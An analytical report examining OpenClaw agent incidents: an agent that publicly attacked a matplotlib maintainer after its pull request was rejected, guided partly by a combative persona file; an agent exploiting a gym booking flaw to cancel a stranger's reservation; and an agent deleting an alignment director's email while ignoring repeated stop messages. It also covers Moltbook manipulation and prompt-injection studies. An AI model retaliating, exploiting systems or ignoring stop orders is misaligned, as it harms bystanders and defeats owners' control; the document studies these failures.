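| Limits | "Don't be an asshole", keep private things private, all else is "fair game" | Remember that you are a guest in someone's life | Delete rules that sound corporate |

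Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the persona file is. It contains no jailbreak (text designed to get a model past its trained refusals) and no instruction to harm anyone. He quotes the blogger Theahura, who called it "a very tame configuration" but suspected that the lines about God and free speech had triggered the agent's behavior.

MJ Rathbun's file looks less mild next to OpenClaw's default, because it lacks the default's warning about public actions. OpenClaw has published that warning in more than one wording, and another copy of the template has the agent check before taking public actions that nobody requested. Either version would have given the model a reason to pause before publishing. The operator's usual reply also discouraged the agent from asking.

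The rewriting prompt could explain the missing warning, because an agent following it would delete employee-handbook rules such as one to be careful with emails and public statements. Many other lines in MJ Rathbun's file match the prompt nearly word for word. OpenClaw's version of the prompt includes the ban on opening with "Great question", the rule about one-sentence answers and the description of humour as natural wit. A Japanese copy of the guide contains the same examples of when to swear.

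The prompt may not have been available when the operator set up the agent. The guide mentions correcting a version in which the filename had become a web address, which often happens when people post filenames on social media, so the prompt had probably circulated before OpenClaw added it to the documentation. If the operator used it, they may have removed the agent's caution about public statements without noticing.

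### From a rejected pull request to an attack

A model that reads a persona file tends to continue in that character. The "programming God" line leads the agent to think highly of its own code before anyone has reviewed it. An agent in that character would assume that a maintainer who closed its pull request had a bad motive, and this one decided that Shambaugh felt threatened.

Of the persona file's instructions, "Don't stand down" is the most closely connected to what followed. The full line includes "If you're right, you're right!" and an instruction not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate" the agent. The agent had a benchmark that seemed to prove it right, although the benchmark had no bearing on whether the task was reserved for a beginner. Once the agent treated the closure as bullying, it had an instruction to resist. It took the same attitude in its work log, where it recorded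 the lesson "Fight back" and planned to keep contributing because "this won't stop me".

The line on free speech could have made publication seem like a matter of principle, since a model could easily treat support for free speech as a reason to speak. But the First Amendment restricts what the American government may do about speech, and doesn't help anyone decide whether an accusation is fair or worth publishing.

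Other lines might have affected how the agent wrote the attack. The ban on hedging fits the way the post stated guesses about Shambaugh's motives as fact. The instruction to be resourceful and search for things fits the research into his record, though the default template has a similar instruction. The passage headed "Call things out" is about warning the owner against doing something dumb, but the heading is broader, and the agent may have applied it to a stranger.

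The file's most direct restraint on how to treat people is "Don't be an asshole". That rule should have prevented the post, but it depends entirely on the model's judgement of its own conduct, and an agent that believes it is exposing discrimination will probably see itself as brave. The ban on leaking private information didn't help much either, because the agent worked from public sources. The next sentence, "Everything else is fair game", permitted whatever these two vague rules had not excluded.

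This evidence shows how the persona file could have led to the attack, but not that it did. OpenClaw loads SOUL.md in every session, and Shambaugh knows of only one attack, so the file's lines can't have made such a post inevitable. A proper test would give the same model the same rejection many times, with and without each line. This would be difficult here because the operator used several models, and Shambaugh's account doesn't identify which one wrote the post.

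### Who wrote the file

Shambaugh sees two ways the agent could have acted autonomously. The operator may have written a combative persona file and neglected the agent, or the agent may have changed the file itself over time (persona drift). He gives no separate odds for the two, but suspects a mixture in which the operator added several lines at the start and the agent made changes later.

The misspellings are good evidence that a person wrote at least part of the file, because language models rarely write "Your a" for "You're a" or "ammendment" for "amendment". The file also has an instruction to tell the user about any change, so if the agent followed it, the operator should have known about every edit. Shambaugh adds that the operator has an incentive to understate their role.

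The operator's account is consistent with the agent having gradually changed its own persona file. The operator claims not to know when "Don't stand down" and the free-speech line were added or changed, and points to the agent's early time on Moltbook as a possible cause. The default file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it, and Shambaugh thinks many of the lines read like AI writing.

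The rewriting prompt weakens that last argument. If the operator pasted it into the chat, the AI-sounding lines came from a single rewrite the operator requested, not from gradual drift. The pronouns support this explanation. In the prompt, the owner writes that one sentence "is what I get", while MJ Rathbun's file has "is what you get!", as if the agent were addressing its owner. An agent carrying out the prompt would naturally make that change. But "Don't stand down" and the line about God are addressed to the agent, so the file seems to combine text from at least two sources.

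Shambaugh's apostrophe test can also be applied to the persona file. In the copy he published, the "Don't stand down" paragraph has curly apostrophes, and every other paragraph with apostrophes has straight ones. Somebody may have typed that paragraph on a phone or in a word processor, as the operator seems to have done with their statement. The agent could also have copied it from a web page, so the apostrophes are only a modest reason to suspect that the operator wrote it.

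An agent can make many edits in a week or so. Bau Lab's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports 707 file edits by three agents over 22 days in February 2026, an average of about 11 per agent per day. But most edits by agents are not changes to a persona, and the total includes essays and daily logs.

The published file may also differ from the one the agent had at the time of the attack, because the agent ran for six more days before the operator released it. A reader named Joe asked what the file looked like after the attack, and whether the agent's experience online had affected it. The agent might have added "Don't stand down" as a lesson from the dispute, in which case the line resulted from the attack rather than causing it.

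The agent published its own copy of the persona file in a farewell post, *My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out*. It matches the operator's copy except that the last several lines are missing. This makes it less likely that the operator invented the file for the statement, but the operator controlled the blog and could have supplied both copies. The match also doesn't show what the file contained on 11 February. The agent gave no clear answer about who wrote the file: "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me."

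Several records could settle the question:

- A version history of SOUL.md would show when each line appeared. Shambaugh asked for this before the operator came forward.
- OpenClaw's session transcripts would show which edits the agent made, because it edits files through tool calls. They would also show whether a message from the operator prompted an edit. A line that the operator typed directly into the file would have no matching tool call.
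- The operator's chat messages from the first eight hours of the 59-hour block would show whether they ordered or approved the attack.
- The provider's logs, if they still exist, would contain the persona that the model received.

The provider's logs would be the best evidence of what the model read. ClawDocs' *SOUL.md Guide* describes an OpenClaw feature that can temporarily replace the persona with another file in memory, at set times or at random, without changing the file on disk. There is no sign that MJ Rathbun's operator used it. In a farewell notice, the operator announced the permanent deletion of the agent's virtual machine, which probably held the version history and the transcripts.

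### Autonomy and the word "rogue"

Shambaugh thinks the exact scenario matters little to anyone but safety researchers. If an agent can drift into publishing an attack, someone can also produce one deliberately, and the target suffers either way. The scenario still matters for prevention, because limiting an agent's edits to its persona file would address drift but wouldn't stop an operator who wrote the combative lines or ordered the attack.

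Some critics distrust the language of autonomous misbehaviour. A reader named Jeff called such agents "simple, reactive mimicry programs" with no feelings, and worried that people were treating this one too much like a person. He may be right about feelings, but a program without them can still publish a post that nobody ordered, and Shambaugh's 75 per cent figure refers only to that possibility.

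Critics have a stronger objection to the word "rogue", which they say hides the human who was responsible. Mark, another reader, parodied the operator's defence as that of someone who pulled a trigger without looking. Criticas thought what the operator did was closer to leaving a gun where a monkey could find it.

"Rogue" also doesn't fit the operator's own account, in which the agent neither escaped anyone's control nor defied its instructions. It blogged about its work and responded without asking, as the operator had told it to, and it pushed back, as its persona file encouraged. The attack may well have been autonomous, in the sense that nobody chose or approved it, but the operator had chosen not to check what the agent published.

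## Other reported incidents

An owner can lose control of an agent even while paying attention to it. Three other well-known OpenClaw incidents began with ordinary errands. In two of them, the owner was messaging the agent when it went too far, whereas MJ Rathbun's operator denied reading the attack before it went online. In the third, a student discovered that his agent had started looking for dates for him.

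### The gym waiting list

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an OpenClaw agent had removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. The agent's owner, whom ABC called Andrew, had asked it to book him into a popular morning class. According to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's news site, the agent got around the booking limits and booked classes months in advance. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked whether the agent could move him up.

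The agent found a weakness in the gym booking software's permission checks and tried it out, cancelling the reservation of the member who was first in the queue. "So, you've moved from #4 to #3 already," it told Andrew. When he asked it to put the member back, it said it couldn't. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* adds that the agent apologised, explained that the member would have to rejoin at the back of the queue, and admitted that it should have tested the move first.

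Andrew had asked what was possible. The agent experimented with another person's place in the queue on a live system, when it could have described the weakness and waited for his answer. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), a signals intelligence and cyber security agency, cited the case as an example of specification gaming, where a system achieves its stated objective in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted.

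The harm was small. One person lost first place in a queue, and IBTimes UK found nothing to suggest that anyone told them why. The agent was open with Andrew about the cancellation and about failing to reverse it, but it wrote to the software supplier only after he told it to.

The evidence for this is weaker than the coverage suggests. Men's Fitness identifies the owner as Andrew Bird, head of AI at the Australian technology company Affinda. Months before the ABC report, Bird published a post on Affinda's website titled *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*. He writes that the agent "could cancel" other members' reservations but doesn't say that it did. He names the model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but not OpenClaw. Bird may have left out the cancellation because it would have looked bad on his employer's website, or the later account may have been embellished.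 He has since taken the post down and declined an interview with the BBC.

Nobody outside the conversation has publicly confirmed the cancellation. ABC quoted the agent's messages, but the booking-software company told ABC that it doesn't discuss specific security matters, according to NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System, Books Slot*. ASD's notice cites the ABC report and adds no evidence. Information Age notes that many readers were sceptical because Bird's company sells AI products to businesses. His early post counts slightly in his favour, since he told the basic story before autonomous hacking became major news that summer. But he was already using the story to comment on Mythos, a new Anthropic model, so it had some promotional value from the start.

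Other outlets then introduced mistakes. IBTimes UK writes that the agent took first place for Andrew, although the agent's message put him third. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* at one point describes the stranger as a participant kicked out of the class, when the agent had removed them from the waiting list.

Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, told Information Age that any agent framework could have done the same. He noted that the reports hadn't specified the model, and said that the latest models from leading laboratories usually reject such behaviour. If Bird's post is right, however, the model came from a leading laboratory.

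### The dating profile

The second case is milder. Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, wanted to explore what OpenClaw could do. The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, paraphrases his instruction to his agent as to join Moltbook "and other platforms". The agent created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where agents look for partners for their owners, and began screening candidates.

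The profile described Luo as someone who would build you a custom AI tool because you mentioned a problem, then take you on a midnight ride to see the city lights. Luo told AFP that he was looking for love, but that the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am, authentically".

The user had not asked for a dating profile, though his instruction was broad enough to cover one. A human assistant would probably have noticed that a dating site is more personal than a discussion forum and checked first. The instruction, as AFP reports it, did not tell the agent to make that distinction or to check. OpenClaw's default rule on public posts also leaves that judgement to the model.

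Luo had no matches, so the known harm is an inaccurate description of him on a public site. AFP doesn't report whether the agent told him about the profile when creating it. Luo is the only source for what his instructions were and for his surprise.

AFP also found a more serious problem on the site, which headlines often merged with Luo's story. One of the most popular profiles, "June Wu", used photographs of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia. Chong had no AI agent, didn't use dating apps and had not consented. She told AFP that she felt very vulnerable and wanted the profile removed. Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thought a human had probably linked an agent to a fake X account that used Chong's pictures. He noted that agents on the platform could only swipe, match, send messages and tip. If he is right, a person impersonated Chong and the agent ran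 the account. Nectar AI, the company behind the site, did not respond to AFP.

### The inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, works on making AI systems do what people intend. On 23 February 2026 she posted that her OpenClaw agent had started rapidly deleting her email, although she had told it to confirm before acting. According to her explanation, which Willison reproduced, she had asked the agent to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and had added, "don't action until I tell you to."

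Yue blamed compaction, the summarising of a conversation that has grown too long. She had typed the restriction into the chat, which grew longer as the agent read her email. Her real inbox was so large that the chat reached its limit, and OpenClaw's summary left out the restriction. The same procedure had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, which never triggered compaction.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Losing the words "don't action" would leave the model free to delete email, but the rest of her request asked only for suggestions. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's later reply to a suggestion that other instructions had encouraged the agent to be proactive. She had already deleted all the "be proactive" lines she could find in its files. "Maybe I missed something," she wrote, "that's the part I haven't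 figured out yet."

Compaction also can't explain why the agent kept going after Yue's later messages. According to Willison's description of her screenshot, she asked what was going on at 6:00 pm, wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one of which had the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". The screenshot doesn't show whether the model received her messages and carried on, which would be a failure of the model, or the framework held them back until the current run had finished, which would be a failure of the framework. Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and killed its processes.

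The restriction would have been safer in AGENTS.md, which is outside the conversation that compaction summarises. Afterwards, the agent admitted that it had violated her instructions, apologised, and reported that it had written a hard rule into its memory to "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute". Saving the rule to a file made it more likely to survive compaction, but the agent had no other basis for its assurance that "it won't happen again".

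Yue was the only person harmed, and accounts differ on how much she lost. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents deleted her entire inbox, while Windows Central puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The screenshot supports the smaller claim better, because one command targeted email from before 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. The agent's commands appeared in the chat as it ran them, so it did not conceal the deletions.

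This case is better verified than the gym incident because Yue described it under her own name, with a screenshot, even though it was embarrassing for someone in her job. She called it a "rookie mistake". Her diagnosis is still an informed guess without the full transcript.

### Other cases and a gap

In an earlier incident, Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave his OpenClaw agent access to iMessage. It sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). Boyd blamed the software, which he called "half-baked". A fault that made the program repeat itself could produce hundreds of messages without any decision by the model to spam people.

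In late November 2026, the AI Incident Database's page on OpenClaw listed five incidents. Three were the matplotlib, gym and inbox cases. In the other two, people used the software against others. In one, unknown attackers disguised malicious skills as useful ones and distributed them, and some of the malicious skills stole passwords or keys. In the other, suspected China-linked hackers reportedly used agents built on Hermes and OpenClaw to break into Taiwanese government systems and take more than 2,564 personnel records. Those agents were apparently doing what the hackers wanted.

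None of the five entries describes an agent that hid that it was AI, built a false reputation with maintainers, or threatened someone. This is weak evidence that such conduct is rare. An agent that passed for a human contributor would not appear in a database of AI incidents, because nobody would know to report it. Threats are easier to notice, but a victim may well assume that a person wrote them.

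### Hostility, deception and overreach

The cases look less alike once we separate hostility, deception and overreach. Hostility here means acting to hurt or pressure someone, deception means leading someone to believe something false, and overreach means going beyond what the owner asked for or allowed. The last column gives the likely role of a persona, as opposed to the task or a technical fault.

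| Case | Hostility | Deception | Overreach | Role of a persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib | Personal attack | Invented thoughts in quotation marks | Disputed, since the operator had told the agent to respond without asking | Plausible |
| Gym | None apparent | None towards the owner | Clear, if the report is accurate | Possible but unsupported |
| MoltMatch (Luo) | None | Inaccurate profile, with no sign of intent | Arguable, because the instruction was broad | Unlikely |
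| Inbox | None | None apparent | Clear | Possible, if "be proactive" lines remained |
| iMessage | None apparent | None apparent | Clear, but perhaps a software fault | No evidence |

The agents overreached in all five cases, but only the matplotlib agent was hostile. It is also the only one known to have a combative persona file. Whether the persona caused the hostility can't be determined, because the accounts of the other four cases don't include the agents' persona files. The matplotlib agent's task may also have mattered, since its work needed the approval of a stranger, who refused it, while a task such as dealing with a gym waiting list offers fewer occasions for conflict.

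A persona could also contribute to overreach without making an agent hostile. OpenClaw's default SOUL.md includes an instruction to be resourceful, which might encourage the agent to look for a way around a booking limit. But trying to complete a task would be enough to cause this, even without that instruction. Bird describes his agent as helpful rather than malicious.

### What the databases count

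Incident databases collect many cases, but their counts depend on which reports their editors or programs accept. The AI Incident Database expands its acceptance criteria as editors meet new kinds of cases, and it encourages people to submit an event when in doubt. Its OpenClaw total therefore depends on changing criteria, and it combines agents' mistakes with crimes that people committed using agents. The page doesn't list Luo's profile or Boyd's messages.

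The AI Incident Database can accept a story that its editors haven't confirmed. Its *Incident 1642*, on the gym, is based on Bird's post and the ABC report, for which Bird was also the source. The entry uses "reportedly" for the cancellation. *Incident 1542* (2026), on Yue's inbox, is based on one news article and describes the agent as attempting to delete email, whereas in other accounts it succeeded. The editors created that entry on 18 June, almost four months after the event, so a count of incidents in recent months will usually be too low.

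The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects and classifies news reports automatically, which makes it faster but less accurate. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* warns of errors and omissions. The monitor's entry *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) is dated 23 February. *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026), dated five days later, has an AI-generated summary that combines deleted emails with lost hard-drive data and a security flaw. The deleted emails in the second entry may be Yue's, which the first entry already covers.

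Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* uses a stricter method. It keeps one permanent record per event, requires a supporting source with a verbatim quotation, and sets aside anything its staff can't verify. This should reduce double counting, but a genuine source can still repeat an owner's unverified story.

Mawson (2026) reports in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents since 2022, including unauthorised deletions, intrusions, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls. The figure covers autonomous agents in general, so comparing it with the AI Incident Database's five doesn't give OpenClaw's share.

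### What case reports cannot show

None of these counts gives the risk of running an agent, because nobody knows how many agents are running or how many incidents go unreported. The relation is simple:

k = N × r × p

Here k is the number of reported incidents, N the number of agents, r the average number of incidents per agent over some period, and p the probability that an incident is publicly reported. Only k is known, and its value depends on which database is used.

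Suppose that 100,000 agents ran for six months and three incidents were publicly reported. If every incident became public, the incident rate r would be 3 / 100,000, or 0.003 per cent. If only one incident in a thousand became public, there would have been 3,000 incidents, and r would be 3 per cent. Three reports are therefore consistent with rates that differ by a factor of a thousand. The number of agents, N, cannot be estimated from OpenClaw's GitHub stars.

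The press is also more likely to cover an alignment director who loses her email to an agent than an accountant with the same problem. Bird's story attracted international coverage only in August. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) notes that AI laboratories were disclosing more serious incidents with their own agents at the time. A collection of press reports will therefore overrepresent ironic or frightening cases relative to dull ones, such as a misfiled document or a slightly wrong email. It will also miss agents that did their work without trouble, which are needed to estimate how often things go wrong.

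Most of these reports also depend on the owner's account. Shambaugh could point to a public attack and a public pull request, but Bird, Luo, Yue and Boyd are the main sources for what they asked their agents to do. An owner who had told an agent to jump the queue would have good reason to claim that it acted on its own. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, raised this problem with AFP, asking whether an agent misbehaved because of bad design or because "the user explicitly told it to misbehave".

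Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing incident reporting relies too heavily on public information to explain why agents fail, and that structured records, including users' prompts, would help. In the gym and inbox incidents, OpenClaw's transcripts would show what the owner asked and what the model had in its context when it acted, but the public accounts contain only selected messages.

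## What observation of agents in public shows

Researchers can estimate the rate of misbehaviour more closely than press reports allow. They collect everything agents post on one site, or the pull requests they submit to many projects, and count the bad cases. Much of this research is about Moltbook, which Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026 and Meta bought in March.

### How agents join and post

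Moltbook looks like the discussion site Reddit, with topic communities, comments and votes. Its rules allow people to read but only agents to post. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an OpenClaw agent joins. The owner installs Moltbook's skill, the agent registers with one request to the site's server, and the owner confirms the account by email and with a post on X. The skill has the agent add a line to its HEARTBEAT.md. From then on, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook every 30 minutes and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

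Whoever runs Moltbook can change what thousands of agents do by editing one of the site's instruction files. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days and used archived copies of the instruction files to identify six changes to them. Hard limits, such as a cap on how often an agent could post, took effect immediately. Agents ignored general advice such as "upvote good posts" until it became a step in the instructions' checklist. A redesign of the checklist at the start of March halved the number of posts per day. When an agent posts something strange, the site's instructions may be the cause, as may the model, the persona file or the operator.

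### Hostile and manipulative posts

Several groups have tried to measure how much of Moltbook is harmful. *When Agents Talk* (2026) gives a count of toxic, manipulative or malicious posts, and *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites a similar count by Jiang and colleagues. Manik and Wang looked for language that prompts other agents to act, according to a summary in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026). *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much content touched on safety.

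| Study | Sample | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Agents Talk* | 228,684 posts | Toxic, manipulative or malicious posts | 18.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 44,000 posts | Harmful posts | 27% |
| Manik and Wang | 39,026 posts | Posts with action-inducing language | 18.4% |
| Zhang, Mei and colleagues | 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments over nine days | Content on safety-related themes | 28.7% |

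None of these figures measures the rate of hostility towards people. The first includes instructions for running commands on an agent's computer and attempts to collect passwords. The third could include a harmless tutorial, and the fourth could include a sober discussion of security. No category is limited to personal attacks on a named human, like the one on Shambaugh.

Studies conflict on the agents' attitudes to humans in general. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found 21 pro-human expressions for every anti-human one. According to a summary by Zerhoudi and colleagues, Riegler and Gautam studied 19,802 posts, reported widespread anti-human sentiment and gave Moltbook a critical risk rating.

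Spam may explain some of the difference. *When Agents Talk* reports that 4,999 posts containing "AI Agents United – No more humans" appeared within one minute on 31 January. One person with a script could have produced all of them. If the paper's classifier marked every copy as harmful, they would make up about 12 per cent of the harmful posts it found in the dataset. In a sample as small as Riegler and Gautam's, the same number of posts would make up a quarter of the total.

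Agents on Moltbook seldom argue with one another. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4 per cent of authors never returned to their own threads, and that only 0.01 per cent of the links between comments and posts were conflicts. The low rate of conflict is mildly reassuring, but agents that never read replies have little reason to argue. MJ Rathbun, by contrast, had a pull request at stake and instructions to respond to comments on it.

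Deception is easier to find. Of the attacks that Zhang, Mei and colleagues identified, 31.9 per cent used social engineering, which means persuading the target to act against its interests, and 3.7 per cent used prompt injection. Adversarial posts drew six times as much engagement as normal ones. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach and Beltoft, 2026) examined 232,000 posts from the first 12 days and found that agents had published passwords, access keys and the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets. It still concluded that Moltbook was more of a "harmless slopocalypse", which understates the risk to the owners of those wallets.

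Counts like these can show how common a kind of text is and how far it spread, but not what its author was trying to achieve. A post urging agents to install a program may come from a thief, from an agent repeating what it read, or from someone who likes the program. There is also no good comparison with people. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of agents' claims about their identity, names the lack of a human baseline as its most important gap. It also did not check that the accounts belonged to agents.

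### Where the 54 per cent estimate comes from

The 54 per cent estimate that Shambaugh cited comes from *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a Tsinghua University paper, and does not measure people posing as agents.

Li started from OpenClaw's heartbeat. An agent that its owner leaves alone should post at fairly regular intervals, while an owner who sends it instructions will disturb the rhythm. For each account with at least five posts, Li listed the times between posts and calculated their coefficient of variation:

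CoV = s / m

Here m is the mean interval and s the standard deviation, a measure of how much the intervals differ from the mean. An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a CoV of 0. Li classed accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as ambiguous. The calculation leaves out comments because agents often write them in response to other accounts.

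The data covered 226,938 posts by 55,932 accounts up to 10 February. Only 9,838 accounts had posted often enough to classify. Of these, 54.8 per cent were human-influenced, 15.3 per cent autonomous and 29.9 per cent ambiguous. The 54.8 per cent is a share of these busier accounts, not of activity, and amounts to 5,387 accounts, or 9.6 per cent of all accounts that posted.

As Shambaugh suspected, "human-influenced" also covers cases where owners only prompted their agents, even if the model wrote every word. Li acknowledges that the method cannot distinguish manipulation from testing, collaboration or artistic performance.

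### How the timing test can go wrong

An agent can post irregularly without help from a person. *Autoreflection* (2026), a study of early Moltbook agents, lists several causes. The agent may respond to a mention, hit a request limit and retry later, or look at the feed and decide not to post. Its owner may also close the laptop or run out of tokens.

The effect is large enough to matter. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts each time with probability p, whatever it did before. The coefficient of variation of its intervals is then

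CoV = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts on half of its wake-ups has a CoV of about 0.71 for the intervals between posts, which is ambiguous under Li's thresholds. To count as autonomous, it would have to post on more than three-quarters of its wake-ups. One long pause can raise the CoV above the upper threshold. With intervals of 4, 4, 4 and 36 hours, the mean is 12 hours, the standard deviation is 16 hours and the CoV is 1.33. This agent would count as human-influenced under Li's method, although its computer may have been off for a day and a half.

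An account can also look more autonomous than it is. A person can write a batch of posts and have a script publish one every four hours, or write an inflammatory persona file once and leave the agent to its schedule. Regular activity, like that on MJ Rathbun's GitHub account, is good evidence that a program carried it out, but it doesn't identify who wrote the instructions.

Li has no set of accounts known to be autonomous or human-influenced, so the main check relies on an outage. Moltbook went offline after a security breach and reset every agent's access token, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reports that human-influenced agents returned first, making up 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours. Elsewhere, Li writes that autonomous agents resumed before human operators did because they didn't need to be reconfigured by hand. These statements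 contradict each other, and the second also conflicts with the token reset.

The dates are doubtful as well. Li describes a 44-hour outage but gives start and end times almost 68 hours apart. *When Agents Talk* records a burst of 96 posts on the evening of 31 January, about three hours after Li says the site went offline.

The estimate also changed quickly. In Li's first version, dated 7 February, 36.8 per cent of classifiable accounts were human-influenced and 26.5 per cent were autonomous. Five days later, after Li added data, raised the minimum number of posts and excluded comments, the figures were 54.8 and 15.3 per cent. Euronews (2026) reported the first analysis on the day Li dated the second. In the first version, posts from irregular accounts also had more signs of promotion, and the accounts' owners were more likely to have no followers on X. Li presented this as independent support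 for the timing test, but both associations disappeared in the second version.

Li's other main claim is that none of six viral themes, including consciousness and hostility to humans, began with a clearly autonomous account. This helps counter headlines about machines plotting by themselves, but it is weaker than it sounds because so few accounts could pass as autonomous. The first account to post an anti-human manifesto had an ambiguous CoV of 0.88. Li attributes the theme to people because its share of posts fell from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent after the outage. But the phrase "my human", which Li traces to Moltbook's own suggested topics, also became about four times rarer.

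Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools and warns that errors may remain. Still, it shows that many prominent accounts didn't follow a simple timer. It provides almost no evidence that half of Moltbook's agents were people in disguise, so it gives little reason to raise the small chance Shambaugh gave that a human author was posing as MJ Rathbun.

### The exposed database

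People could pose as agents on Moltbook. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers found a database key in the code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser. Such keys are harmless if the database restricts what each visitor may see, but Moltbook hadn't set up those restrictions. The key gave access to 1.5 million agents' tokens, 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages. Anyone with an agent's token could post under its name.

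Outsiders could also rewrite existing posts. Moltbook's first fix blocked access to the tokens but left posts open to editing, which Wiz proved by changing one. The researchers had contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and the site closed the last hole at 01:00 the next morning. Wiz does not report how many other people had used the flaw before then. An agent's name on a post from the site's first few days is therefore poor evidence that the agent wrote it.

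Even without the flaw, a person could post through the interface that agents used, and Moltbook could not tell them apart. The database listed only about 17,000 owners for the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Wiz concluded that Moltbook was largely people operating fleets of bots. This is true of who owned the agents, but someone with 88 agents is unlikely to be writing all their posts. Most of the agents were probably idle, since Li found posts from fewer than 56,000 accounts by 10 February.

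### Pull requests from coding agents

On GitHub, agents' work has a clearer outcome, because a maintainer either merges a pull request or doesn't. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex alone created more than 400,000 pull requests in two months.

Most of the measured agents are commercial products such as Codex, GitHub's Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Developers typically use these for tasks in projects they already work on. MJ Rathbun chose its own projects and submitted code through an ordinary account, so a search for the labels of commercial products would miss it. No one appears to have counted the pull requests from OpenClaw agents.

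Acceptance rates for the commercial agents vary widely. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) gives an average of 83 per cent for Codex and 45 per cent for Copilot. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports the highest rate for Claude instead, so the ranking depends on which projects the researchers sampled. Acceptance also seems to depend on who reviews the code. Chowdhury and Ferdous found that maintainers merged 68 per cent of pull requests reviewed only by humans and 45 per cent of those reviewed only by automated reviewers.

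The closest comparison with the matplotlib case is *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of 1,105 closed pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster. Since May 2025, the monthly acceptance rate has ranged from 53 to 69 per cent. Small projects accepted 64 per cent and large ones 44 per cent.

These rates overstate the agents' success, because the person who merges the code is often the one who asked for it. Operators merged their own agent's work in 81 per cent of the accepted Codex fixes, 84 per cent for Claude Code and 95 per cent for Cursor. An agent that submits code uninvited to someone else's project probably has less of it accepted. When the researchers reran rejected fixes, most of the claimed improvements did not appear. Matplotlib's maintainers similarly decided that the gain from MJ Rathbun's change was too fragile to be worthwhile.

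### What agents do after a rejection

Maintainers usually reject these fixes quickly and without giving a reason, according to *Merged, Not Measured*. An agent therefore often gets less explanation than Shambaugh gave. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites work by Ehsani and colleagues, who looked at agents' pull requests in general and found that most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the request, duplicates, and code that failed to build or pass its tests.

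No one appears to have published a measurement of how often agents retaliate. Research on pull requests mostly covers whether maintainers accepted the code, how long that took and what was wrong with it. MJ Rathbun published its attack on a separate blog, so a dataset of pull requests would contain only the comment that linked to it. To measure retaliation, a researcher would have to follow each agent after the rejection, including on other sites.

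The study would also have to be large. If no agent retaliates in n independent rejections, the true rate of retaliation is below roughly 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, so ruling out a rate above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 rejections without retaliation. The rejected agents would need a memory, somewhere to publish and standing permission to respond. The many rejected pull requests from commercial coding agents are not a substitute, because an agent that stops when its task is finished has little opportunity to retaliate.

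### What agents take away

Agents also read each other's posts, and an OpenClaw agent may save some of what it reads in its own files. Researchers have tested this process in the laboratory. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe Moltbook agents as having no persistent memory across sessions, but a standard OpenClaw agent does have one. Researchers who study Moltbook from outside see the posts but not the agents' files.

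Moltbook text could also affect later models trained on it. When Brach and Beltoft trained an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on posts from the site, its truthfulness score fell from 0.366 to 0.187. The drop doesn't prove that the posts were deceptive, since other careless writing might have a similar effect.

The operator's suggestion that Moltbook influenced MJ Rathbun's persona file is hard to check because nobody has published a list of what the agent read there. The operator's phrase "last two weeks or so" would put the agent's start at around 3 February, after Moltbook had fixed the flaw that let outsiders rewrite posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues have released a collection of posts that covers those days, so an investigator could search it for the wording of "Don't stand down". A close match from early February would make the operator's suggestion more believable, though the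 operator, rather than the agent, could have copied the line from that post.

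## Experiments on memory and persona files

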